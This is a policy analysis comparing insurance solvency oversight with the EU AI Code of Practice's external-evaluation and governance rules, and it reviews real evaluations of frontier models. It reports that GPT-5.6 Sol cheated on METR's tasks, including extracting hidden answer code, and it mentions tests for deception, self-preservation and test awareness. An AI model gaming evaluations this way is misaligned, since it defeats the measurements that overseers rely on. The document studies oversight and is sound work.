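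In a 2008 passage that Lavelle and colleagues quote, CEIOPS said that a supervisor who discovers a problem the ORSA missed must deal with the problem and also find out why the insurer failed to identify it. That failure may be just as worrying as the problem itself. This gives insurers a reason to look for problems, since a problem will do them more harm if the supervisor finds it first.

Supervisors may also object to how an insurer carries out its ORSA. When the European association of mutual insurers argued that the process exists to benefit the insurer's managers, EIOPA answered that supervisors could still ask for changes if the process did not give them the information they should have. A supervisor could therefore tell the invented insurer to include a projection at its five-year average in every ORSA, even if the board had not thought of it.

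The strongest sanction is a capital add-on. Suppose the supervisor adds €30 million to the insurer's SCR of €200 million. Its own funds of €300 million would then cover only 130 percent of the requirement instead of 150, and the insurer would need another €22 million to reach its board's minimum of 140. But Article 37 allows add-ons only in exceptional circumstances. The supervisor must show, for instance, that the insurer's risks differ significantly from the assumptions behind its SCR, or that its governance is too weak to identify or manage its risks properly and other measures are unlikely to correct this in time. An optimistic profit forecast alone meets neither condition, so the supervisor would more likely start with questions and a request for new projections.

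The prospect of an add-on can also make insurers less candid. The CEA objected to the guideline on comparing an insurer's risks with the SCR's assumptions, because the draft rules made a departure from those assumptions one of the criteria for an add-on. EIOPA left insurers to judge when a departure is significant, as long as they can justify the answer. An insurer in a borderline case therefore has a reason to conclude that its departure is not significant. Its staff may speak more freely to a consultant who reads the same analysis, because a consultant cannot raise the insurer's capital requirement.

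Supervisors must approve an internal model for the SCR, and any major change to it, before the insurer uses it. They therefore examine some of the mathematics that the insurer also uses in its ORSA. This approval does not cover the business plan, and in the CEA's view an insurer could use quite different methods beyond the first year. EIOPA confirmed in 2011 that an insurer may use a separate capital model for its ORSA that does not meet the standards for an approved one.

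### What auditors check

Statutory auditors examine an insurer's annual accounts, and the directive requires them to tell the supervisor promptly if they learn of certain serious problems, such as a breach of the SCR. They don't have to search the insurer's projections for such problems, so this duty doesn't make them reviewers of the ORSA.

From 30 January 2027, the amended directive will extend auditors' work to the solvency balance sheet that larger insurers publish. Its assets and liabilities are valued under Solvency II rules, which can differ a good deal from those used in the annual accounts. The change matters to the ORSA because every projection has to start from the insurer's present position. If the invented insurer has set aside €40 million too little for claims it already owes, its own funds are really about €260 million before tax, and its current solvency ratio is 130 percent.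 An auditor who finds the error will correct the projection's starting figures.

The audit does not cover the other columns. An auditor who confirms the €300 million has no duty to ask whether future business will produce a combined ratio of 94 or 98 percent. The balance sheet does not contain the stress tests, the planned rescue measures or the board's conclusion that the insurer can afford a dividend. Insurers do not publish their ORSA results, so investors and analysts cannot check them either. A reader who sees that an auditor has approved the balance sheet could easily assume that the approval covers the whole solvency assessment, when it covers only the starting point.

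### Stricter rules in Ireland and in international guidance

Ireland's central bank requires the head of the actuarial function to give the board an opinion on each ORSA. The opinion covers the range of risks, the adequacy of the stress scenarios, the appropriateness of the financial projections, and compliance with the rules on technical provisions. EIOPA's guidelines give the actuarial function a defined task in the ORSA only for the last of these.

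The difference would matter to the invented insurer. An Irish actuary would have to judge whether its projections were appropriate, so she could hardly ignore a combined ratio four points better than the recent average. She would also have to look at all three years and put her name to her conclusion. Irish actuaries already had some experience of such work, since life insurers there had to produce a report on plausible threats to their financial condition. Lavelle and colleagues thought in 2010 that this report would be a useful starting point for an ORSA.

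The Irish opinion may still come from inside the insurer. The head of the actuarial function can be an employee or a consultant, and the insurer appoints her either way. Ireland has made internal challenge more specific and more personal, but not independent of the insurer.

The International Association of Insurance Supervisors, whose global standards are not binding law, kept CEIOPS's idea of an independent review. Guidance under its Insurance Core Principle 16 calls for a suitably experienced person to review the ORSA's effectiveness independently, either internally or externally. It gives the example of a chief risk officer who reports to the board or sits on it. At many insurers that officer has overseen the ORSA from the start, so an insurer could follow the guidance without anyone new reviewing its forecast.

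### What shorter guidelines could change

The directive gives supervisors access to the ORSA, so EIOPA's 2026 proposal to delete more than a quarter of its guidelines cannot remove that access. No outside review is compulsory, so the proposal would not end one.

It could still affect how well an outside reader can check the ORSA. A supervisor who wants to know why the board accepted 95 percent depends on the insurer's record of the discussion, and EIOPA's guidance sets out much of what that record should contain. The guidance also sets out much of what should be in the governance review, which was supposed to make a separate check of the ORSA unnecessary. The directive requires only that this review be regular and internal, and leaves the rest to more detailed texts.

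The actuaries' objection that good practice may exist because the guidelines do has some merit here. In 2012 EIOPA defended one deletion by citing other rules that covered the same subject. Each further deletion defended this way leaves fewer such rules. An insurer with a strong risk function will probably keep documenting its debates, but one that documented them only to meet EIOPA's expectations might stop. Its supervisor would then have fewer records to review at the insurer that most needs scrutiny.

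## What does the Code of Practice require of external evaluators and internal functions?

Under Appendix 3.5 of the Code, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, developers commit to having external evaluators test a model before its release, in addition to testing by their own staff, unless one of two exceptions applies.

In a hypothetical example, a developer's safety framework places a model in the critical tier for cyber-attacks once it completes 40 percent of a set of 100 hacking tasks. The developer sells access to models below that tier to anyone, but only customers it has vetted can use models at or above it. The developer's staff test a new model, which completes 32 percent of the tasks. An external evaluator then gives the model better tools and more time to correct its mistakes, and it completes 47 percent of the same tasks.

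### When a developer can skip the outside test

The first exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already on record, which the Code calls a safe reference model. The developer must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause harm. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on short benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer must not know of any other difference that would materially increase the risk.

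A flagship model that beats its predecessor will usually fail the benchmark condition, so the exception mainly helps developers release smaller or cheaper versions of models they already sell. A weaker copy of a well-tested model rarely needs the full evaluation again. But the exception can also let an error in the earlier evaluation go uncorrected. Suppose the invented developer's model scored 32 percent in its own tests last year, and a cheaper version now scores the same. If better elicitation would have raised both scores to 47 percent, comparing the two models won't reveal that both were underestimated.

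The reference model may never have had an outside test either. Any model released before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as a reference model if the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A later model must have gone through the full risk assessment, and the AI Office must have received its Model Report. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped.

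Developers may use the second exception if they fail to appoint a qualified evaluator despite an early search. The Code gives the example of a public call open for 20 business days. Developers must then allow for the additional uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

The Code doesn't say how large that allowance should be. With a measured score of 32 percent, the invented developer could add five points and stay below the tier, which starts at 40. It would need to add at least eight points to reach the tier, and the real error was 15. The developer may well know its measured score when it chooses the allowance.

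The exception also applies regardless of why the search failed. Every qualified evaluator might have been busy, or they might all have refused the developer's fee, deadline or confidentiality terms, a failure the developer could have avoided. A developer that uses either exception must justify this in the Model Report, so the AI Office can at least ask what terms it offered.

### What evaluators need and what they get

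A qualified evaluator must know the risk well and have experience of testing models. It must also keep sensitive information secure and, if it needs commercial secrets, agree to keep them confidential. The Code suggests signs of expertise for evaluation teams in general, such as holding a relevant doctorate, having developed a widely used evaluation method or having worked in the field for three years.

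External evaluators should get the same standard of access as the developer's own team. Where appropriate, this includes the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, the reasoning the model writes out before it answers, and technical data from inside the model. If the public version refuses every dangerous request, even an expert testing it will learn little about how much more someone could do by getting round the safeguards. Evaluators should also have enough computing power, engineers who can help when a test breaks down, and relevant information such as past test results. The suggested period of at least 20 business days applies to them too.

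Most of these promises depend on the words "adequate" and "appropriate", and evaluators have often had to work with less. If the invented developer allowed only one week with the public version, those restrictions might lead the evaluator to measure 25 percent, compared with the developer's own 32. A careless reader of the Model Report could take the lower figure as confirmation that the model is safe.

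Developers may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of an external test without the evaluator's express permission. Otherwise they could train the next model to refuse the 100 tasks in the test, and it would look safer without being safer when an attacker asked for something slightly different.

### What the developer must do with the result

The invented developer now has two figures, 32 and 47, on either side of its limit. It can't leave out the higher one, because the Model Report must contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks. The developer must also explain why it chose this evaluator and describe whether and how the evaluator's input informed the decision to release the model.

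Under Measure 7.4, the Model Report will also include any available reports from the evaluators themselves, as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. Including a report doesn't mean that the developer endorses it. The evaluators should keep control over the publication of their findings, but a developer could try to prevent publication through the confidentiality terms of the contract. Evaluators who sign such terms may be able to share their findings only with the AI Office.

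The Code does not say which result counts when the developer's and the evaluator's results conflict. The developer might argue that hardly any attacker could match the evaluator's methods. This would be a fair point if the evaluator had retrained the model using access that no outsider will ever have. But the argument fails if the evaluator used only tools that anyone can buy, because signatories have to match the elicitation skills of likely attackers.

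The developer might also attribute the gap to chance. If both teams were equally good at elicitation and each drew its own 100 tasks from a large pool, a gap of 15 points or more would arise about 3 percent of the time. Chance is an even less likely explanation when both teams use the same tasks, since neither can have drawn an easier set. The teams could check whether chance explains the gap by repeating the tests and reading samples of the model's attempts to see where it failed for the developer and succeeded for the evaluator.

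### What the evaluator leaves untested

If the developer accepts the 47 percent figure, it has to treat the model as having reached the critical tier. Under its existing framework, it must then allow only vetted customers to use the model and assess the risks again. The evaluator has corrected an error that the developer's staff could have repeated indefinitely, because they did not know how to get better performance from the model.

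The Code requires developers to define measurable tiers of model capability for each of the four risks that every signatory must consider. They must include at least one tier that the model has not reached and justify how the tiers keep the risks acceptable. If the invented developer had set its critical tier at 50 percent, both results would have fallen below it and the better test would have changed nothing. Appendix 3.5 doesn't require the evaluator to assess whether 40 or 50 percent is the right limit.

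Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the AI Office is enforcing rules whose meaning still depends partly on the developers' own criteria. Someone has to decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and developers don't have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public classification that would make the choices visible without dictating them. Her claim about disclosure is a little too strong for signatories, who must justify their acceptance criteria to the AI Office and keep track of their key decisions. But they can justify the limit they chose without mentioning stricter limits they considered and rejected.

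Developers can also try to excuse a result after seeing it. Some of their frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which allow a developer to change its safety approach if competitors release capable but potentially unsafe models. If a rival had already released an unrestricted model that scored 60 percent, the invented developer could say that its own model, which scored 47 percent, added little danger. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, the AI Office told signatories in July 2026 that they should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

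An evaluator also can't infer much about how much harm would follow from a model's success rate on hacking tasks. Suppose the developer estimates that releasing the model raises the yearly chance of a major attack by 0.1 percentage points, and that such an attack would cost €2 billion. The expected harm is €2 million a year. If the true increase is 0.5 points and the cost is €10 billion, the expected harm is €50 million a year. The evaluator's measured success rate of 47 percent is compatible with both figures. Developers don't have to give such figures, since the Code also accepts a qualitative estimate such as "moderate".

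After restricting access, the developer may decide that the remaining risk is acceptable and release the model. The rules on model evaluations cover safeguards as well as abilities, so an external evaluator might test the vetting process or try to get past the filters. However, Appendix 3.5 does not specify how many of the developer's tests an outsider must repeat, and the evaluator does not have to agree with the developer's conclusion. The evaluator is in a similar position to the auditor of an insurer's solvency balance sheet, who has no say on the projections.

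### Can an evaluator be independent of a developer that pays it?

The Code defines an independent external party as one with "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the signatory or its subsidiaries and associates. The party must also reach its conclusions free from the signatory's control, which contractual safeguards and conflict-of-interest policies help ensure.

The Code's wording fits a reading that allows developers to pay evaluators better than a strict reading, on which any fee creates financial dependence. It rules out dependence but does not mention payment, and contractual safeguards make sense only if the evaluator and the developer have a contract. In the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), the AI Office likewise sought advice on the standards that evaluators should meet when developers engage them. On the strict reading, only volunteers, public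 bodies and evaluators with other sources of money could do the work, and many developers might end up using the exception for developers whose search for an evaluator fails.

On that looser reading, the size of the fee relative to the evaluator's income matters. Suppose one evaluator earns €10 million a year, including €500,000 from the hypothetical developer, and another earns €1 million, including €600,000 from the same developer. The first could lose this client and carry on, while the second would probably have to dismiss half its staff. Both might call themselves independent because they set their own test methods and share no owners or directors with the developer.

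The AI Office is working on a way to tell them apart. At a workshop in July 2026, it presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports that participants suggested clarifications, including on how to score financial and management independence. The AI Office says its views may change as the field develops. Scoring suits a question of degree and would give developers a reason to choose the first evaluator over the second, though the choice would still be theirs.

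A more diversified evaluator may still depend on AI developers as a group. If all of its €10 million comes from them, it could risk offending one developer, but perhaps not becoming known in the industry as difficult. The Code's definition does not clearly cover this, because it refers only to dependence on the signatory and its associated companies.

For its own tests, the Commission rather than the developer appoints the experts, and it checks their independence more broadly. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires it to consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and an expert's contracts with the developer concerned or any other developer over at least the previous 12 months. The expert must also declare any interests. A recent contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert.

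### Testing after release

Under Measure 3.5, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to a model after its release, unless the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer". This access includes the most capable version on the market and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Each signatory selects its evaluators but must publish its criteria for assessing applications.

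These later tests can correct a low result from before the launch. An evaluator with only a week might measure 25 percent, and another might reach 47 percent a month later. The developer would then have to update its Model Report if the new figure materially undermined its reasons for release, but by that time attackers might also have had the model for a month.

The Code explicitly protects evaluators at this stage from retaliation. A developer may not sue them or cut off their access because of their tests or published findings, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules, such as not disrupting the service on purpose or misusing users' data. They must also follow the developer's procedure for disclosing weaknesses, but that procedure can't delay publication for more than 30 business days unless exceptional circumstances require a longer delay, for instance if the findings would help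 attackers.

The Code contains no equally detailed protection for evaluators who test a model before release. They have to rely on the definition of independence, Measure 7.4 and the terms of their contracts. Because their findings can delay a launch, a developer has more reason to pressure them than those who test the model afterwards.

### The developer's own checks

External evaluators see a model for a few weeks. The people who could question its tiers, severity estimates and release plans all year round work for the developer. Measure 8.1 commits signatories to defining four responsibilities for managing systemic risk, which overlap only partly with the functions that insurers must have:

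| Task | EU insurer | Signatory of the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Oversee risk management | The board, which must also challenge the ORSA | A committee of the supervisory body, or another suitable independent body |
| Manage the risks of the business | Heads of underwriting and other departments | Executives in charge of research or products |
| Support and monitor risk management | Risk management function | An executive who does not run research or products, such as a chief risk officer |
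| Give an expert view of the calculations | Actuarial function | No separate function |
| Check legal compliance | Compliance function | No separate function |
| Give assurance on the process | Internal audit function | Internal audit or an equivalent, with outside help "as appropriate" |

A developer that adopts all the arrangements in the right-hand column, as appropriate for its risks, is presumed to have fulfilled Measure 8.1. It may instead divide the responsibilities in a way that suits its governance and complexity. The general rule assigns tasks to internal and external assurance providers only "if available", so a developer without internal auditors does not automatically break its commitment. By contrast, even a small insurer must have all four key functions.

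Small and medium-sized developers can follow a less demanding version of the safe route. For example, one member of the supervisory body can oversee systemic risk, and the whole body can provide assurance by periodically reviewing the process.

The Code's safe route is stricter than EIOPA's ORSA guidance in one respect, because the executive who monitors systemic risk must not also be responsible for research or product development. At the invented developer, the head of products could not sign off the 32 percent as chief risk officer. But the chief risk officer's responsibilities include conducting the risk assessments as well as monitoring the process, so the officer's staff, like an insurer's risk managers, may produce the work they are supposed to question.

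The party responsible for assurance could catch this, since it reports on whether the developer's processes are adequate. It might find that the testers never compared their elicitation methods with attackers' methods. An external auditor who reviewed the process for the same purpose would not be an external evaluator under Appendix 3.5 and would not normally run the hacking tasks. A developer can therefore have outside assurance about its procedures without any outside measurement of its model, or the reverse.

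The oversight committee would naturally be the one to ask why the critical tier begins at 40 percent. However, the Code does not expressly require it to challenge the conclusion of each Model Report, whereas EIOPA's guidelines require an insurer's board to challenge the ORSA. The closest provision is Measure 8.3, which commits signatories to promoting a healthy risk culture. Its examples include staff being able to challenge decisions about systemic risk, surveys that find employees comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against those who give information to the authorities. Signatories can promote a healthy culture in other ways.

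The Code commits developers to giving responsible staff enough people, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters because a risk officer who suspects that 32 percent is too low can't check without access to the machines that the research department wants for its next model. The Code doesn't include the fitness checks and reporting rights that protect an insurer's key functions, and it gives the AI Office no power to have an unsuitable chief risk officer replaced.

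Signatories also review their safety framework at least once a year after a model's release. They assess whether it suits their current and expected models, record any times they failed to follow it, and plan remedies where this could happen again. The review resembles the internal review of governance that EIOPA relied on when it dropped the separate check of the ORSA.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes Measure 8.1 as the part of this commitment that most needs clarification. It offers developers a detailed checklist and interprets the measures partly through the general EU principle that a rule should have practical effect. Under that principle, a developer with many staff and dangerous models would struggle to argue that internal audit was not "appropriate" for it. The publication also points to good practice in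 other safety-critical industries, but it does not make the safe route a requirement.

### How external testing survived the drafts

The first draft of the Code, published in November 2024, already called for independent testing before release. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* quotes a commitment to "sufficient independent expert testing", for example by the AI Office and appropriate third-party evaluators. The final Appendix 3.5 does not list the AI Office as a tester, but the AI Office has a separate power to test models.

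During drafting, the Berlin think tank interface argued that third-party assessment should be the default, with an exemption only for developers that could not find a qualified assessor within four weeks. It thought a firm rule would encourage new evaluation organisations to enter a young market by assuring them of demand. It also wanted the AI Office to accredit assessors. The final text contains something close to the four-week search rule, since 20 business days are four working weeks. But it also exempts similarly safe models, and the AI Office's planned scoring system falls short of accreditation.

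The third draft appeared on 11 March 2025 (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025). *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, noted that some technology industry bodies complained about "burdensome" external risk assessments. *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, a comment by Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, academics and civil society groups, instead welcomed external evaluations of some models because they bring in a wider range of expertise and make people more likely to trust the results.

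Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its general purpose AI code of practice* (2025) reports that there was talk of removing the external evaluation requirement before the final version kept it. The final Code requires external evaluators to carry out a set of model evaluations. If the industry bodies described the third draft accurately, this is a narrower job than the one they had objected to, because an assessment of the whole risk would also have covered its probability and severity. The negotiations may therefore partly explain why the external evaluator in the invented example doesn't address probability or severity.

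### How binding all this is

A company that has not signed the Code has no obligation under Appendix 3.5. If its model poses systemic risks, it must still comply with Article 55 of the AI Act, which requires developers to evaluate such models and assess and mitigate the risks. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Commission and the member states' AI Board accept the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Developers may choose another way, but they must persuade the AI Office that it is adequate.

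The Commission lists 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Some of the others are small firms whose models may never fall under the safety chapter. xAI signed only that chapter. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign.

Signing the Code makes enforcement more predictable for companies, because the European Commission says it will focus on whether signatories adhere to the Code. Companies that don't sign lose that legal certainty, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), and Bertuzzi reported that signatories could also expect smaller fines. A signatory that ignored Appendix 3.5 would risk losing these benefits, which gives its voluntary promise some force.

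The AI Office has been able to enforce the underlying law since 2 August 2026. Later that month, it sent its first binding requests for information, which covered external model evaluations among other subjects. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says the Commission did not name the recipients, which reportedly included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. If the invented developer received such a request, it might have to explain why it released a model after an outsider had measured 47 percent. It could be fined for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.

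If the answers aren't enough to judge compliance, the AI Office can test the model itself. Article 92 of the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 92*) also lets it test models to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from its scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. Under its rules for the scientific panel, the Commission pays panel members for such tasks, so they don't depend on a fee from the developer they examine.

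Experts acting for the Commission can also get more access than Appendix 3.5 guarantees. The implementing regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, allows the Commission to request the model's parameters and every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Commission can order the developer to switch off any logging that would reveal what the experts are doing. If it sees an urgent risk of serious damage and a likely breach of the AI Act, it can keep a model off the market while it prepares its case. These powers are for particular cases, however, and no rule requires the AI Office to test every model before release.

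The AI Office is considering a closer form of outside testing. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published in November 2026, invites experts to a workshop on "embedded" evaluators, who would work inside a developer for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. They could see internal models and incident records that a visiting tester would miss. They would also spend months beside the people whose work they were judging, so participants may discuss rotating individual evaluators and imposing cooling-off periods. The agenda also includes how to resolve disputes when an evaluator wants to widen the scope of an assessment.

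## What have external evaluators of AI models found and missed so far?

There is little public evidence of how developers have applied the Code's rules on external testing. No full Model Report appears to be public, and no developer appears to have announced using either exception to external testing. The available evidence comes mainly from system cards (developers' reports on a model's tests, published at its launch), evaluators' posts and developers' answers to surveys.

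Evaluators have caught real errors, but often only when they had far more access than a normal test before release allows.

### Who tested which models

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared the practice of eight developers with the Code. It listed these outside tests for one recent model from each:

| Developer and model | Outside testers | Main subjects | Longest access |
|---|---|---|---|
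| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Deception, self-preservation, awareness of being tested | Not given |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine named organisations, including METR, SecureBio and the British and American government institutes | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, automated AI research, deception, ways round the safeguards | Two to three weeks |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unnamed companies and civil society groups | Weapons, hacking, autonomous systems, risks to society | Three to five weeks |
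| xAI, Grok 4 | Unnamed | Not given | More than five weeks |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | CAICT, a Chinese government academy | General safety | Not given |
| Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud | None mentioned | | |

Developers supplied some of these answers themselves, and outsiders can't judge the work of testers whom Google and xAI do not name. Some of the gaps broke no promises, because the Gemini version in the table dates from May 2025, two months before the Code, and Meta never signed the Code.

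OpenAI gave external evaluators two to three weeks, less than the 20 business days the Code suggests. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research and the British institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time, an evaluator can run tests it has already built but has little chance to design new ones or rerun any that break down.

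Under the Code, evaluators are to receive "appropriate" access, and Charnock and colleagues propose three levels to make that term more specific. At the lowest level, evaluators can only send the model requests and read its answers (black-box access), and they learn very little about how the developer built it. At the middle level, they also see some of the model's internal data, such as the probabilities it assigns to the next word, and receive substantial background information. At the highest level, they can examine everything inside the model and retrain it. The researchers suggest the lowest level for minor updates and the highest for models whose abilities have increased sharply.

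All the technical access that the survey describes developers giving is black-box access. OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai offered versions of their models without the training to refuse harmful requests, but their evaluators still had to judge from the outputs alone whether the model was holding anything back.

Coverage widened in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot with METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the pilot and examines the danger that AI agents used inside these companies might act against their developers' wishes. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to the reasoning they write out before answering. This let METR examine models before the companies had decided whether to sell them, which is not possible when testing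 is timed for a launch.

### Government testers and private ones

METR is funded by donations. It accepts no payment for its evaluations, though developers give it free access to their models. Google pays its outside testers, some of which are commercial firms. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government bodies.

A government institute that tests every leading developer's models in the same way can compare them. The British institute uses 95 narrow hacking tasks in four tiers of difficulty. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 percent of the expert tasks on average, against 68.6 percent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and 52.4 percent for OpenAI's own GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 also completed a simulated 32-step intrusion into a company network in two out of ten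 attempts. An insurance supervisor has a similar advantage when it compares competitors' business plans. A developer will find it harder to keep describing its new model as a modest improvement once someone has run the same tasks on its rivals' models.

Private testers can also make such comparisons, as METR does. But a contractor hired by one developer may see only that developer's model, and may have agreed not to discuss it.

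### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. A longer horizon suggests the model could do more AI research without help. In June, METR (2026) considered whether GPT-5.6 Sol had reached the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's internal safety policy.

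OpenAI gave METR the final version of Sol, a second version with fewer restrictions, and the model's unedited reasoning. METR found that Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

The score depended on how METR counted these attempts. Suppose a model tries ten tasks that take people about 20 hours each, solves four honestly and cheats on three. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 40 percent and its horizon is shorter than 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70 percent and the horizon is longer than 20 hours. Leaving out the three cheating attempts gives four successes in seven, or 57 percent, so the horizon is still longer than 20 hours, but the estimate rests on less evidence.

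METR's time horizon estimate for Sol varied greatly depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. Counting them as failures, METR's usual method, gave about 11.3 hours (95 percent confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Discarding them gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

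METR nevertheless concluded that Sol had not reached the Critical threshold, relying on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but the outside measurement had failed, and some of the evidence that replaced it came from the developer. METR's main contribution was to publish the failure. A reader who saw only the 11.3-hour figure would have placed Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 without knowing about the problem.

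METR reports no change to the model or its release as a result of the test. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR says this review changed none of its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on confidential information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

### A reassuring test at Anthropic, and a closer look

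Anthropic has set an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company reaches this threshold when its models let it make two years of progress in one. By then it plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. Anthropic has to do this expensive work by the time it reaches the threshold, and it judges for itself whether it has. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, list an "updated threshold" for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report.

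Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Its *System Card* (2026) says that internal measures did not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development attributable to AI, and that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination".

That testing was limited. METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days, half the period suggested in the Code, and used five tasks. It did the work unpaid and wrote the first draft of the summary, which Anthropic could edit. METR stated that the work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. A hurried reader of the system card might not notice that a result can be consistent with a claim without being a strong test of it.

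METR was meanwhile studying the same subject in much more depth. It analysed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff from mid-August to late October, and published the results on 5 November, six weeks after the system card. Since October 2025, Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. Its best guess, Rodriguez reports, was that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up.

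These figures do not show that the system card was wrong. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra 0.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, just short of double. The same calculation gives about 1.4 at the bottom of METR's interval and about 2.4 at the top. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but called it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, judged that the threshold had already been crossed, in a comment quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

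The September test covered only one model, which was about to go on sale, so it could not have revealed the speed-up as clearly as the later study. That study included scores from three internal models more capable than any the public had used. Thezvi points out that someone who looks only at public models can argue that progress has continued at its old pace apart from one jump. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

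Some of METR's other evidence is weaker. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees with access to the company's most capable internal model reported that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, but people often misjudge how much a tool helps them. The benchmark trend doesn't depend on employees' impressions, although it covers only well-specified tasks.

Outsiders cannot check the most important part of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing what drives the speed-up would be commercially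 damaging and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a serious reason, since a faster race would add to the danger METR was studying, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgement without seeing much of the evidence behind it.

McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised an analysis by Anthropic of where the company stood against its own policy, along with new safety and security measures. The outside study had at least led Anthropic to publicly promise a fuller answer than the reassuring sentence it had given in a system card.

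METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration either, according to thezvi, but the data showed one. Outside evaluators read the same research as developers and can start from the same reassuring assumptions.

### Reviews of Anthropic's reasoning

METR found a weakness in Anthropic's argument without running any new tests. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic called the risk from automated research "very low". METR (2026) concluded in May that the report did not adequately support this. Anthropic had cited a survey of its staff, but the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that such surveys rarely produce well-calibrated answers. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before it could automate all of it.

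Anthropic changed the report, and METR reached the same verdict in its updated review. By November, METR was describing the kind of partial acceleration it had said the report neglected. A good critic can therefore catch an optimistic argument before anyone has the measurements to refute it, much as a director might question the hypothetical insurer's 94 percent figure before the year's claims come in.

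Anthropic also revised an earlier report, on the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 sabotaging its work, while METR was reviewing it. METR (2026) examined versions dated 11 February and 3 March, and expected the public text to be updated to match the later one. This suggests that review can change a document, though it does not prove that METR's comments caused each change.

Access varies even between reviews of the same report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal version of its August report, and called the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

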